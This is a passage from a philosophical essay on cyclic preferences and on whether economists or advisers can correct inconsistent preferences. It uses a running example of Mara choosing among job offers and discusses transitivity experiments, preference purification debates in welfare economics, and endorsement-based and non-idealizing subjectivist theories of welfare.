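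The label "intentional" may still be too strong. Nielsen and Rehbeck point out that people who agree with a rule and expect to follow it anyway gain little by letting it choose for them. Some of Herweg and colleagues' participants may have declined transitivity for this reason and then left their cycles in place because they were tired. Participants changed their minds about a condition between the start and the end in about 10% of cases, but Herweg and colleagues reply that those whose violations counted as intentional did so much more often than those whose violations counted as mistakes (29% against 3%). Fatigue is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result.

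One of their examples shows why a sensible person might keep a cycle. A random number from 1 to 100 determines the prize in each of three gambles:

| Gamble | 1–40 | 41–70 | 71–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | €24 | €5 | €5 |
| B | €14 | €14 | €3 |
| C | €9 | €9 | €9 |

Someone who hates missing out on a much larger prize might choose B over A, to avoid winning €5 when he could have had €14. He might choose C over B, to avoid winning €3 when he could have had €9. But he might choose A over C, to avoid winning €9 when he could have had €24. In an earlier experiment with similar gambles, 21 of 100 people made this cycle of choices. Such a person cares about what he gave up, like Maurice, who minded staying home only when the alternative was mountaineering. If he may include what he gave up in the description of each option, his preferences are not cyclic.

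### Revealing a preference or making one

Even when people accept a condition and willingly change their choices to fit it, they may be forming a new preference. One participant in Nielsen and Rehbeck's online study said that the choices that conflicted with the rule had been the hardest to make, and reported switching them all to what the rule would pick. This person seems to have used the rule to settle choices that were nearly tied. This is reasonable, but it does not show that he or she had preferred the rule's choice all along.

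Research on preference reversals shows that the preferences people express can depend on how they are asked. In three experiments reported in *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, Slovic and Lichtenstein asked people to choose between two bets and later to price each one separately. One bet in each pair gave a better chance of winning, and the other offered a larger prize. People who chose the bet with the better chance often put a higher price on the other. Slovic and Lichtenstein explain that people pricing a bet start from the amount they could win and then adjust it, so the size of the prize affects the price more than the choice.

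A reversal also creates a cycle. Suppose someone chooses the safer bet over the riskier one but prices the safer bet at $5 and the riskier one at $8. If these prices are what the bets are worth to her, she prefers the safer bet to the riskier one, is indifferent between the riskier one and $8, prefers $8 to $5, and is indifferent between $5 and the safer bet. We cannot tell from her answers whether the choice or the prices represent what she values. Many psychologists conclude that people often construct their preferences when asked, by a process that depends on the question.

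This affects the proposal to repair Mara's preferences by giving up the one for which she would pay least. Her three sums are prices, and if naming a price makes her think about salaries, she may offer more for a better-paid post than her choices would suggest. The adviser could check by asking how sorry she would be to lose each post, or which comparison she feels surest about. If her answers rank the strength of her preferences differently than the sums do, he has no reason to treat the sums as the true measure.

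People's explanations of their choices can mislead too. In experiments on *choice blindness*, researchers ask someone to choose between two things, such as photographs of faces, and then secretly hand over the one the person rejected. Many people do not notice, and they explain why they chose it. So if Mara gave fluent reasons for a repaired ranking, they would be poor evidence that she had held it before. She is unlikely to forget which job she preferred the way people forget a face, but she could easily misremember why.

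Eyster, Li and Ridout (2022), in *A Theory of Ex Post Rationalization*, formally model how people might adopt preferences that justify what they have already done. In their example, Bob buys a $100 ticket to a basketball game, and a snowstorm hits on game day. The game is worth $180 to him, but he would pay $200 to avoid the drive. Counting the ticket, he loses $100 if he stays home and $120 if he goes. He should stay home, but then he must admit that buying the ticket was a mistake. If he goes and persuades himself that the game is worth $300, the ticket and the drive seem justified.

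According to the theory, Bob chooses both an action and a set of preferences, *v*, to maximise

(1 − γ) × (his real utility) + γ × (utility according to *v* − the most he could have had according to *v*).

The number γ, between 0 and 1, measures how much he cares about justifying himself. If he stays home, his best total is −100. If he goes and adopts the inflated value, the second term is zero and his total is −120(1 − γ). He therefore goes if γ is greater than one-sixth. If the ticket had been free, he would have had nothing to justify and would have stayed home.

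The same process could produce a coherent ranking for Mara. Suppose she had already turned down the clinic post in favour of research when the adviser pointed out her cycle. As long as she prefers the clinic to research, she has to think she made a mistake. Giving up that preference would remove both the cycle and the regret. She might sincerely say she had always wanted the research post, and the adviser might think he had helped her discover this. But if she had turned down research instead, she might have given up a different preference just as sincerely.

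Eyster and colleagues do not test whether this happens when people remove inconsistencies. Their theory also does not predict which way participants in the experiments would revise, because someone who has accepted a rule and then broken it could justify either decision by giving up the other. The theory does suggest asking Mara, before she has turned anything down, how she would repair her preferences. If she gives the same answer later, whichever post she has refused in the meantime, her answer is probably not a rationalization.

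### From gambles to jobs

These experiments support transitivity better than any other condition Mara might have to accept. Most people in Ohio and Bonn chose to be bound by it, and the students at Cornell removed nearly all their cycles. But the choices were about prizes of at most $30 or €60, or imaginary retirement incomes, and most participants were students.

Cycles are also easier to correct among the gambles than among Mara's jobs. Bayle and colleagues point out that in two of Nielsen and Rehbeck's three tests of transitivity, one gamble was clearly better than the others, with a higher average prize and less risk of a bad result. Anyone who produced a cycle there was probably not paying attention, and would recognise the mistake on a second look. Mara has considered all three jobs carefully, and none is clearly best. Her choice is more like one among gambles with similar average prizes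 but different risks, where people have more reason to keep their first choices.

People can also give up a preference for one bet over another without rethinking anything else. But if Mara gives up her preference for the clinic over research, she may have to change her view of how much she cares about helping patients.

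## Correcting preferences for policy: the dispute in welfare economics

Mara's adviser can ask her which preference she would give up, but a government choosing between two pension schemes cannot ask everyone the schemes affect. It often has only a record of what people bought or how they answered a survey. Economists who want to judge such schemes by people's preferences have therefore tried to correct those preferences from the record alone. *Preference purification*, a term from the philosopher Daniel Hausman, is the attempt to reconstruct the preferences people would have if they were free of error.

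### Choices that depend on the context

Welfare economists traditionally infer people's preferences from their choices. This works only if people choose the same way when nothing relevant has changed. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) discusses several experiments in which people did not. In one, published in 1998, Read and van Leeuwen let workers choose a free snack to be delivered a week later, from a menu of healthy snacks such as apples and unhealthy ones such as Mars bars. Some workers chose just after lunch and others in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier. The researchers also varied whether the snack would arrive after lunch or in the late afternoon. Among workers with the same delivery time, those who chose in the late afternoon were more likely to pick something unhealthy.

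In another experiment, Kahneman and two colleagues asked some students to choose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. They gave other students the mug first and asked what price they would sell it back for. Both groups could leave with either the mug or the money, but the median value was $3.12 for the choosers and $7.12 for the sellers.

A worker's hunger today seems irrelevant to what he should eat next week, and the wording of the offer seems irrelevant to what a mug is worth. But we cannot infer from this whether the workers really wanted apples or Mars bars, or whether $7.12 was too high or $3.12 too low. Economists face the same difficulty as Mara's adviser, who could see that her preferences were circular but not which one to correct.

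Some mistakes are easier to identify. Energy suppliers sell the same electricity under different tariffs, and customers often fail to pick the cheapest. Infante and colleagues accept that this is a mistake, since we can safely assume that people want to pay less for the same thing. Unlike snacks and mugs, the tariffs have a correct order, by price, that does not depend on anyone's judgement.

### Keeping the comparisons that never vary

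The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a cautious procedure in 2007, which has four steps:

1. Describe each choice by the options available and the circumstances in which the person chose, such as the time of day. The circumstances are features that the planner considers irrelevant to the person's welfare.
2. Discard choices that the person made while unable to attend to the available information or make proper use of it.
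3. Using the remaining choices, rank *x* above *y* if and only if the person never chooses *y* when *x* is available.
4. Leave every other pair unranked.

If a worker takes the apple after lunch but the Mars bar in the late afternoon, the planner ranks neither above the other. But the planner ranks the apple above a stale roll if the worker never takes the roll when he could have an apple.

This procedure can never produce a cycle. Suppose it ranked research above teaching, teaching above the clinic, and the clinic above research. Each ranking would mean that Mara never chooses the lower post when the higher one is available, so if she were offered all three, she could not choose any of them. But she has to choose one, and her choice rules out at least one of the rankings.

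If she always takes research when all three are available, the planner can no longer rank the clinic above research. The other two comparisons still hold, so research is the only post with nothing ranked above it. If her choice varies from day to day and she takes each post at least once, none of the three comparisons holds, and the planner can say only that the factory post is worst. The planner has not had to decide which of her preferences was a mistake, but he has assumed that her choice from all three posts is evidence of what is best for her, even though it may depend on which two she happened to compare first.

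The planner's judgement enters at the first two steps. At the first, he decides what counts as an option and what counts as a mere circumstance, which Broome thought nobody could do without judging people's preferences. At the second, he decides which choices to discard. If he thinks hunger distorts attention, he will discard the late-afternoon choices and may conclude that the workers prefer apples. If he thinks people who have just eaten cannot imagine being hungry, he will discard the after-lunch choices and may conclude that the workers prefer Mars bars.

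Bernheim later limited this discretion. According to Thoma's *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics* (2020), Bernheim's revised test counts a choice as a mistake only if the person understood the options in a way that conflicted with information they had, and would otherwise have chosen something else. The workers knew what apples and Mars bars were, so the planner would have to keep both sets of choices. He would then often have no ranking to offer, and these are the cases in which policymakers most want advice.

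### Computing what an unbiased patient would want

In *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility*, Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001) designed a procedure that always gives an answer. Suppose a doctor has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient who once answered a survey about her health. In one question, she compared living in a certain state of poor health with a gamble between full health and death, and said the two would be equally good if the chance of full health were 90%.

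If we give death a utility of 0 and full health a utility of 1, expected utility theory implies that her state of health has a utility of 0.90. Bleichrodt and colleagues think this figure is probably too high, because people's answers to such questions do not fit expected utility theory. They fit *cumulative prospect theory* better, which Tversky and Kahneman (1992) developed to describe how people actually choose. On this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a starting point, and losses affect them more than equal gains. They also give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. The procedure corrects for both tendencies:

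1. Record the chance of full health, *p*, at which the patient is indifferent.
2. Assume that she answered as prospect theory describes.
3. Work out what utility, *U*, would have led her to give that answer.
4. Use this utility to choose a treatment by expected utility theory, with the true probabilities and no extra weight on losses.

For the third step, suppose the patient takes the state she would have for certain as her starting point. Full health is then a gain of 1 − *U*, and death is a loss of *U*. She is indifferent when the weighted gain equals the weighted loss:

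*w*⁺(*p*) × (1 − *U*) = λ × *w*⁻(1 − *p*) × *U*

Here *w*⁺ and *w*⁻ are the weights she gives to the probabilities of gains and losses, and λ is the extra importance of losses. Solving for *U* gives

*U* = *w*⁺(*p*) / [*w*⁺(*p*) + λ × *w*⁻(1 − *p*)].

Tversky and Kahneman's weights have the form

*w*(*p*) = *p*^γ / [*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ]^(1/γ),

with γ = 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses, and they estimated λ at 2.25. The patient therefore treats a 90% chance of full health as if it were about 0.712, and a 10% chance of death as if it were about 0.170. Her corrected utility is

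*U* = 0.712 / (0.712 + 2.25 × 0.170) ≈ 0.65.

The correction could change her treatment. Suppose she will remain in this state without treatment, and an operation offers a 70% chance of full health and a 30% chance of death. The operation's expected utility is 0.70, which is lower than the uncorrected utility of her current state (0.90) but higher than the corrected one (0.65). A doctor who used the corrected utility would therefore operate, even though the patient had said she would need a 90% chance of success.

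Bleichrodt and colleagues have some evidence for their correction. Another way to measure utility is to fix the gamble and ask people which certain outcome would be equally good. Expected utility theory implies that both methods should give the same utilities, but in practice they do not. In an experiment, the correction removed the discrepancy. This is a good reason to think prospect theory describes how people answer these questions, but it does not show that the patient would want her doctor to decide by expected utility theory.

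The doctor has to judge which of her tendencies are errors. Suppose he regards her fear of losses as a bias but accepts the way she weights probabilities, much as Buchak accepts that people may give extra weight to security. He would set λ to 1 but keep the probability weights. The chance of full health then counts for about 0.53 × 0.35 = 0.19, and the risk of death for about 0.33 × 0.65 = 0.21, so he would not operate. Two doctors with the same answers from her, and the same theory of how she gave them, could therefore treat her differently because they disagree about which tendencies are errors.

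Bleichrodt and colleagues recommend the correction only when nobody can discuss the inconsistencies with the patient, and they admit that it is controversial whether true underlying preferences exist. Their procedure is easier to defend as a way of making a decision that cannot wait than as a way of finding out what the patient values.

### The rational agent inside the person

Infante and colleagues object that purification relies on an assumption for which there is no psychological evidence. They mainly criticise the work of Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who support *nudges*, changes to how options are presented that steer people's choices without removing any options. In Thaler and Sunstein's best-known example, cafeteria customers tend to take whatever food is displayed most prominently, and the director has to decide what to put at the front. Thaler and Sunstein want her to make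 customers better off by the customers' own judgement. They count a decision as bad if the customer would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

This advice helps the director only if a customer without those limitations would choose the same food wherever it was displayed. Infante and colleagues therefore argue that purification treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent inside a psychological shell. The agent has consistent preferences, which the shell distorts before they become choices.

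They test the idea by imagining Joe, who takes whichever of cake or fruit is at the front of the display, and SuperReasoner, who is exactly like Joe but has none of his limitations. SuperReasoner knows everything about the health effects of fruit and the pleasure of eating cake, but he may still be unable to work out which is better overall, because no known method of reasoning settles how much pleasure is worth how much health. He shares Joe's inclination to take whatever is at the front, and if his reasoning has not settled the matter, he makes no mistake by following it. So his choices may depend on the display just as much as Joe's do.

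Even if SuperReasoner should pick one of the two arbitrarily and stick to it, as a defender might say, that would not help the director. She cannot know which one he would pick, and his arbitrary choice would tell her nothing about Joe.

Psychologists often distinguish a fast, automatic system of thought from a slow, reflective one. Infante and colleagues argue against identifying the rational agent with the reflective system, which they say evolved later and seems mainly to help the automatic system when it runs into difficulty. We have no reason to expect the reflective system to produce a complete and consistent set of preferences by itself.

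They make a related objection to correcting probability weights. The patient whose choices are corrected behaved as though she had misjudged the chance of death, but the survey told her the chances, and she could have repeated them correctly if asked. Removing the biases from prospect theory yields expected utility theory, but it does not follow that she was trying to follow expected utility theory and made an error.

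Savage's change of mind about Allais's gambles is a more favourable example, because Savage accepted expected utility theory. He rewrote the gambles as lottery tickets and noticed that both choices depended on whether he would exchange $500,000 for certain for a ten-in-eleven chance of $2.5 million, which he would not. Infante and colleagues point out that he had introduced a third choice and trusted it more than the other two, and that another sequence of reflections might have led him to a different conclusion. Savage was entitled to settle his own conflict this way, but an economist who does it for people who have never accepted the theory is not correcting them by their own standards.

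Infante and colleagues accept that economists may adjust data to fit a model, a practice they call *regularisation*. A model of unemployment may assume that every worker has one home, although some have two and some have none. An economist using the model has to assign each worker a home, but nobody would say that she has discovered where they truly live. Similarly, a doctor who needs a workable model could fit a patient's answers to expected utility theory. Infante and colleagues would object only if someone presented the result as what the patient really wanted.

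### Hausman's sugar binges

Hausman replied that economists can sometimes identify purified preferences without assuming any inner agent. His example is someone who generally cares about her health and appearance but occasionally binges on sugar and deeply regrets it. From her ordinary psychology alone, we can infer that health and appearance matter more to her than the pleasure of sweets, and that she would choose fruit over cake if she were not subject to some flaw. However, Hausman rejected the purification method of Bleichrodt and colleagues as question-begging.

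In their rejoinder, *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden explain that by an inner rational agent they mean only an assumed capacity to form preferences that do not vary with context, and that they never accused anyone of believing in a literal agent inside the head. They then retell Hausman's example of Joe, who cares about his health and appearance but also thinks that small pleasures matter and that people should sometimes be spontaneous. Hungry in the cafeteria and looking at the cake, he decides that this is a time for spontaneity. Later, he notices his waistline in the mirror and regrets eating the cake. But if he had not had enough money for it, he might equally have regretted having to eat the fruit.

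Hausman can call Joe's choice of cake a mistake only if he trusts Joe's judgement at the mirror over his judgement in the cafeteria. Asking Joe which judgement reflects his true self may not help, because his answer could also depend on where he is when we ask.

Infante and colleagues are right that regret in one setting is weak evidence, but their example does not refute Hausman's, because it adds a second set of judgements that his binger may not have. We could ask her while she is hungry and standing in front of the cake. If she says even then that she would rather not eat it, but eats it anyway, her behaviour departs from a judgement that does not vary with the context, and it is fair to say that she values her health more. If her judgement does change with her surroundings, as Joe's does, her regret does not show which judgement to trust. An economist who trusts the judgement Joe makes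 at the mirror is probably relying on the common opinion that people should eat less cake.

### Coherence without an inner agent

Preferences can be purified without assuming an inner agent if purification relies on structural rationality instead. On this account, a person's purified preferences are those she would have if she were structurally rational and her attitudes were otherwise as close as possible to her actual ones. This does not require that some process in her mind already produces these preferences. She might become coherent because a friend pointed out the conflicts in her attitudes, or by luck.

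Hausman's example can be restated in these terms. Someone intends to stay healthy, believes that this requires taking fruit instead of cake, and believes that the choice is up to her, but intends to take the cake. Replacing her intention to take the cake with an intention to take the fruit makes her attitudes coherent.

This account has two difficulties that assuming an inner rational agent would have avoided. The first is that the purified preferences are hypothetical. If a rational agent inside Joe preferred fruit, then in a sense Joe would already prefer it. But why should it matter to him what a more coherent version of himself would prefer? This is hard to answer for someone who believes that satisfying a preference is itself what makes a person better off, because Joe does not have that preference.

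The answer is to treat preferences as evidence of welfare. Hausman denies that being well off consists in getting what one prefers. He thinks that people's preferences are usually a good guide to their welfare if they concern their own lives, rest on accurate beliefs and are free of rational flaws. A hypothetical preference can also be evidence. Suppose two situations differ only in that a person is coherent in one and not in the other. If her preferences in the coherent situation are a good guide to what is good for her there, they are plausibly also a good guide to what is good for her in the incoherent one.

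The incoherent person might misuse what she was given, for instance by swapping her apple for a chocolate bar. Giving her an apple may therefore be a bad policy, but eating one could still be good for her.

The second difficulty is that several coherent versions of a person may be equally close to her, as Mara's adviser found when he looked for the smallest repair. The woman in front of the cake could also become coherent by giving up her intention to stay healthy. The suggested solution is to break such ties with widely shared beliefs about what is good for people. Health is usually good for people, so we should prefer the version of her that still intends to stay healthy. These beliefs would not outweigh coherent preferences. If she consistently and knowingly preferred a life with a lot of cake, that preference would be better evidence of what is good for her than a generalisation about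 health.

This is a sensible way to estimate someone's welfare, but the tie-breaker comes from outside the person. In the cake example we may not need it, because someone who stopped intending to stay healthy would probably have to revise many other attitudes, such as her reasons for exercising and seeing a doctor. Mara's preferences give no such reason to choose one repair over another. A planner who believed that caring for patients was generally good for people could use that belief to select the coherent version of Mara that ranks the clinic first. He might be right that the clinic would be good for her, but this would not show that she valued it most.

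### Desires that do not settle the choice

Thoma tries to save the best of purification without imposing a planner's values. She starts from what she calls the anti-paternalist ideal, that economists should measure people's welfare by their own views about what is good for them or what they want. She then presents a dilemma for anyone who appeals to hidden, consistent preferences. If these preferences are actual states of mind, everyone who chooses inconsistently is acting against what they really prefer. This describes weakness of will, but people who make Allais's choices do not seem weak-willed. If the preferences are hypothetical, they may have too little to do with the person. If someone already knew everything, they might have no wish to read, but it does not follow that reading is of no interest to them now.

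Thoma escapes the dilemma by appealing to the desires from which people form their preferences. Joe wants food that is healthy, tasty and cheap. When he has to choose, he combines these desires into a preference. He can make a mistake, for example if he wrongly believes that the cake contains no sugar, and an economist can correct this by Joe's own standards. But his desires may also be too vague to settle how to weigh taste against health. In that case he can choose cake on one occasion and fruit on another without making a mistake.

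On this view, Bernheim and Rangel's procedure has a good rationale. If someone chooses one option over another in every context, that option probably serves their desires better. If their choices vary with context, their desires probably do not determine which option is better, and the economist should leave the two unranked. Infante and colleagues asked why preferences should be free of context effects. Thoma does not have to claim that they should, because she takes context effects as evidence that a person's desires are imprecise.

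Mara's cycle might have the same explanation. She may want interesting work, good colleagues and the chance to help people, without having settled how much each matters. Each comparison would then make one of these desires more salient, and each of her three preferences would be a permissible way to combine them. An economist trying to repair her preferences would have no hidden ranking to recover. But Thoma's explanation is only one possibility. A person's choices could also vary because she applies precise desires carelessly, or stay the same because a bias affects her in every situation. An economist who treats steady choices as a guide to someone's desires has to assume that such biases are rare.

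Thoma also admits that her approach allows some paternalism, since it lets economists overrule people about the means to their own ends. She asks why, if we defer to people about their ends even when they are wrong, we should not also defer to them about the means.

### Protecting opportunity

Sugden, one of the critics of the inner agent, concludes that economists should stop ranking options on people's behalf. In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), he proposes the *opportunity criterion*, which counts people as better off whenever they gain options and lose none. Economists can apply the criterion to people with incoherent preferences because it does not refer to preferences. Sugden thinks of economists as addressing citizens rather than a planner who looks after them, and each citizen needs a reason to accept an institution. Citizens who know that their choices vary with context may still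 want to be free to make them.

By this criterion, Mara is better off with offers of all three posts than with any two of them, and an economist can conclude this without removing the cycle from her preferences. But the criterion does not help her decide which post to take. It also cannot compare sets of options unless one contains the other, so it cannot rank a policy that would leave her with research and teaching against one that would leave her with only the clinic. Most real policies open some opportunities and close others, so an economist would often need a further standard to compare them.

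The criterion also assumes that having more options is always in a person's interest, which is a value judgement. Someone trying to give up sugar might reasonably want the cafeteria to stop selling cake. The criterion also gives customers' choices the same standing as any others when a supermarket has used scents to change what they want. Thoma objects that Sugden has not shown such a radical change to be necessary, since Bernheim and Rangel's procedure, interpreted in terms of desires, survives his criticism. Thoma seems right about the argument from the inner agent. But Sugden also has an independent reason for his proposal, since he doubts that it is an economist's job to decide what is good for people.

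### The values economists rely on

Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2026), in *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices*, argue that economists cannot settle these disputes without saying which values they accept. They compare three:

- *Normative individualism*: one option can be better for a person than another only if the person would choose it over the other in some context, and it must be better if the person would choose it in every context.
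- *Consumer sovereignty*: in each context, what is better for a person is whatever the person chooses there.
- *Normative context-independence*: what is better for a person does not change with the context.

If people chose the same way in every context, economists could accept all three. When choices vary with context, consumer sovereignty and context-independence conflict. If Joe takes cake when it is at the front and fruit when it is not, consumer sovereignty implies that what is better for him changes with the display, and context-independence implies that it does not. Thaler and Sunstein keep context-independence and give up consumer sovereignty, while Sugden does the opposite. Bernheim and Rangel can keep both, but only by setting aside the choices that vary.

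Normative individualism does not settle Joe's case, because the food he chooses depends on the context. But it does limit what economists may conclude. An economist who decides in advance what welfare consists in, such as being patient or having pleasant experiences, may recommend something that a person would never choose. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev consider individualism the value most worth keeping, and they think economists should spend less effort defining welfare and more explaining what counts as an error.

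They propose *consumer autonomy*, a weaker form of consumer sovereignty, which treats a person's choice as showing what is better for them only if they know about any irrelevant features of the context that influence it. The cafeteria director would tell Joe that he tends to take whatever is at the front, and then let him choose. She still has to decide which influences are irrelevant and should be mentioned, but she no longer has to decide what he would want without them. If she were wrong about the display, she would therefore do less harm than if she had relied on that opinion to work out his preferences.

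Lecouteux and Mitrouchev also require people to accept the influence on their choice, because knowing about it is not always enough. A smoker who is trying to quit may understand exactly why he reaches for a cigarette and still wish that he did not. Mara may know that each comparison between posts draws her attention to a different concern and be content to let it. Her choices would then meet both conditions, although her preferences would still form a cycle.

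## When the person rejects the condition, and the option of leaving attitudes uncorrected

Suppose Mara knows everything her adviser knows about her preferences. She sees that they form a cycle, and she cannot escape it by redescribing the posts, because the clinic is the same job to her whatever she turns down for it. She accepts that an exploiter could take $600 from her. But each of her three preferences still seems right to her when she considers it, and she would rather keep the cycle than give one of them up for consistency.

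Many people would react differently. A traveller who kept paying to exchange holiday tickets might settle on a ranking of the destinations as soon as she noticed that she was paying to get back the ticket she started with. That ranking would plausibly be her own, because she reached it by a standard she accepts. Mara has thought about the same facts and drawn the opposite conclusion.

If coherence is part of what valuing is, a ranking the adviser worked out for her anyway could still be hers, even though she rejects the ban on cycles. Alternatively, it might be hers only if she endorsed the ban. Or perhaps no ranking is hers, and her values are as incoherent as her attitudes.

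### Whether Mara needs a reason to be coherent

The adviser might try to change Mara's mind by giving her a reason to be coherent. Niko Kolodny argued in *Why Be Rational?* (2005) that people have no reason to be coherent as such, though they often have reasons for the particular attitudes that would make them coherent. If the research post has better prospects than the clinic post, Mara has a reason to prefer it, but she would have that reason even if her preferences did not form a cycle. The risk of losing money is a reason to be careful about trades, and she can be careful without changing her preferences.

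He also explained why they seem to have one. Suppose someone believes she has conclusive reason to see a dentist but does not intend to go. Calling her irrational has force because it draws her attention to a reason she already thinks she has. According to a review of his book *The Normativity of Rationality*, Kiesewetter argues that the reasons people think they have do not explain why they should always satisfy coherence requirements. He also finds it unclear what a rational requirement could be if people need not have any reason to comply with it.

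Kolodny's explanation gives the adviser even less to use against Mara. She does not believe she has conclusive reason to prefer research to the clinic, so he cannot remind her of such a belief.

Kolodny and others treat reasons as primitive, meaning that they can't be explained by anything more basic. In *Are There Reasons to Be Rational?*, Olav Gjelsvik replies that anyone who takes this view should accept that some reasons are reasons to be rational. This has some appeal, since someone who thinks reasons need no deeper explanation can hardly object that reasons to be rational lack one. But even if Gjelsvik is right, his argument shows only that Mara has a reason to change her preferences. The adviser still has no evidence that she valued the posts in a particular order before she changed them.

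A defender of Dorsey's view does not need to take a side in this debate, because the view makes coherence part of the definition of valuing, much as being struck is part of the definition of fragility. A glass can be fragile even if nobody has a reason to strike it. Similarly, Mara could value research most because she would rank it first if she were coherent, even if she had no reason to become coherent. Kiesewetter's worry does not apply either, because a definition does not require her to do anything.

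With this defence, the defender cannot call Mara's refusal a mistake, because if the condition requires nothing of her, she breaks no rule by keeping her cyclic preferences. He has to say that she may refuse for as long as she likes, but that her dispositions determine what she values.

That is hard to believe of Mara. The adviser tested her by showing her the cycle, roughly as one might test whether a glass is fragile by striking it, and she kept all her preferences. The defender could reply that a glass wrapped in packing paper is still fragile even though it survives a blow, and that her refusal protects her preferences in the same way. This might be true if she were refusing out of pride, or if she stopped wanting the clinic whenever she forgot about the adviser. But without some evidence of this kind, the defender is only assuming that she has a ranking.

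Dorsey also has reason to hesitate, because his argument starts from the premise that a person's good cannot be alien to that person, and a ranking that Mara has examined and rejected seems alien to her. He could point out that people sometimes reject accurate descriptions of their values. A son may insist that he does not care what his father thinks, yet be miserable after every criticism, and his misery is evidence that he cares. But nothing Mara feels or does suggests that she ranks research above the clinic.

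The defender has a stronger case if Mara's attitudes are beliefs about which post is better for her, because contradictory beliefs cannot all be true, whether or not she minds the contradiction. But someone who knowingly rejects the condition could also reject the transitivity of "better", as some philosophers do, and then her beliefs would not contradict one another.

### Valuing as desiring to desire

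A theory that gives weight to Mara's refusal has to explain why a person's attitude to her own preferences should matter. David Lewis offers an explanation in *Dispositional theories of value* (1999), where he argues that something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. For Lewis, to value something is to desire to desire it. The recovering addict desires the drug but does not desire to desire it, so he does not value it. The ideal conditions are those in which we imagine the thing as fully as we can, and they do not include coherence.

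Lewis calls his theory subjective because it analyses value in terms of our attitudes, but he denies that whatever we think about value is automatically true. People can be wrong about what they would want to want if they imagined it properly.

His account of valuing extends naturally to comparisons if we say that someone values one thing above another when she wants to prefer it. Mara's refusal could mean that she wants to have each of her three preferences, in which case her values form the same cycle as her preferences. Or it could mean that she objects only to the adviser's interference and has no wish either way about what she prefers, in which case she values none of the three posts above another. She would have a ranking only if she wanted to be rid of one of her preferences, as the addict wants to be rid of his craving, and she does not.

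A critic may ask why attitudes about attitudes should have so much authority, since a desire does not obviously gain authority by being about another desire. Suppose a woman wants a colleague to fail and wishes she did not. Most of us side with her wish, but perhaps only because it is more decent than the desire it opposes. A man who pities beggars and wishes he did not has a similar conflict, yet few people would conclude that he does not value kindness.

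The same question arises about endorsing a coherence condition. Suppose Mara did approve of being consistent. Her approval would be one of her attitudes, along with her concern for patients and her interest in research. Why should that approval eliminate her preference for the clinic rather than count as one consideration against it?

A defender of endorsement could answer that approving of a rule means letting it decide particular cases. This is a good answer as long as Mara approves of the rule, but people also judge rules by their results. If she learned that consistency would mean giving up her preference for the clinic, she might reasonably stop approving of the rule, as some participants in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment did when they dropped rules that conflicted with their choices. An adviser who held her to her earlier approval would be treating everything she cares about as open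 to correction except her opinion of the rule.

### When endorsements conflict

Mara's endorsements might also be incoherent. She could approve of the ban on cycles and want to keep each of her three preferences, although she cannot follow the ban and keep all three. We could ask which of these endorsements she would most like to have, but her answers might conflict too, because attitudes about other attitudes can be incoherent like any others.

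She might also accept the ban but be torn about how to apply it. On some days she thinks she should drop the preference she would pay least for, and on others the one she has held for the shortest time. The adviser cannot resolve this by telling her to use the best method, because she is undecided about which method that is. A committee that disagrees about how to vote would have the same problem if someone suggested settling the disagreement with the best voting procedure.

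If Mara were already coherent, she would probably endorse whichever repair had made her so. A Mara who ranked research first would be glad to have lost the preference that stood in the way of the research post, and a Mara who ranked the clinic first would be equally glad to have lost a different one. Successful brainwashing could produce the same approval. A person's approval after a repair is therefore poor evidence that it was the right one for her, and her approval beforehand counts for much more.

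A better procedure is to take small steps, each of which the person approves in advance. Someone who is exhausted might agree to sleep before deciding, then to talk to a friend, and then to reconsider one of her preferences. No outsider overrules her at any point. But the order of the steps may affect the outcome, since an early conversation about money could change how she thinks about everything afterward. The procedure also doesn't help the adviser get past Mara's refusal, because she does not agree to the first step.

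If a ranking is hers only when she endorses it, then the adviser's ranking is not hers, though it would become hers if she adopted it later. She does not have to adopt it, even if every coherent version of her would rank the posts that way. Such agreement would be a surprising fact about her, and she could still decide what to make of it.

Endorsement cannot decide every case, however. The nurse who believes that promotion both would and would not be good for her might say she does not mind contradicting herself, but one of her beliefs is still false. A person's refusal matters more when the condition applies to preferences that do not aim at truth.

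### Leaving the attitudes as they are

Some subjectivists hold that people's attitudes can determine their good without any correction. *Subjectivism without Idealization and Adaptive Preferences* (Lemaire, 2020) defends this view against an objection about people who have adapted to oppression. A girl whose society bars women from education may stop wanting to go to school, and it seems wrong to conclude that school would do nothing for her. Many subjectivists respond by asking what she would want if she were autonomous. Lemaire argues that this mistakenly erases or replaces her attitudes, and that subjectivism without idealization can explain why her well-being is not limited to getting the few things she has learned to want.

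Eden Lin's *Why Subjectivists About Welfare Needn't Idealize* (2019) could provide such an explanation. On Lin's view, whether something is good for a person depends on whether she favours it in the same possible situation in which she has it. If the girl would love school once she was there, school would be good for her, even though she does not want it now. She would actually have this attitude in that situation, so we need not ask what an ideal version of her would want.

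Defenders of idealization disagree about its conditions, which is another reason to avoid it. Murphy (1999), who defends a simple theory based on actual desires, compares several proposals. Richard Brandt called a desire irrational if it could not survive clear and repeated judgements about established facts. Railton asked what a person would want himself to want if fully and vividly informed and free of cognitive error and lapses of instrumental rationality. Mara's cycle would pass Brandt's test, since she already knows the facts and has thought about them repeatedly. It would fail Railton's only if cyclic preferences are a lapse of instrumental rationality, which is part of what she disputes.

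A theory based on actual desires can handle most conflicts between desires by weighing satisfactions against frustrations. Suppose the engineer wants the exciting work abroad with a strength of 6 and wants to be near her parents with a strength of 5. Going abroad satisfies the first desire and frustrates the second, for a net score of 6 − 5 = 1. Staying scores 5 − 6 = −1. The theory therefore ranks going abroad as slightly better for her, without requiring her to give up either desire. It also explains why she would still have something to regret, since going frustrates her desire to be near her parents.

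We can try the same method on Mara, measuring the strength of her preferences by the sums she would pay. Each post would satisfy one of her preferences, because she prefers it to one alternative, and frustrate another, because she prefers a different alternative to it.

| Post | Preference it satisfies | Preference it frustrates | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Research over teaching (300) | Clinic over research (100) | 200 |
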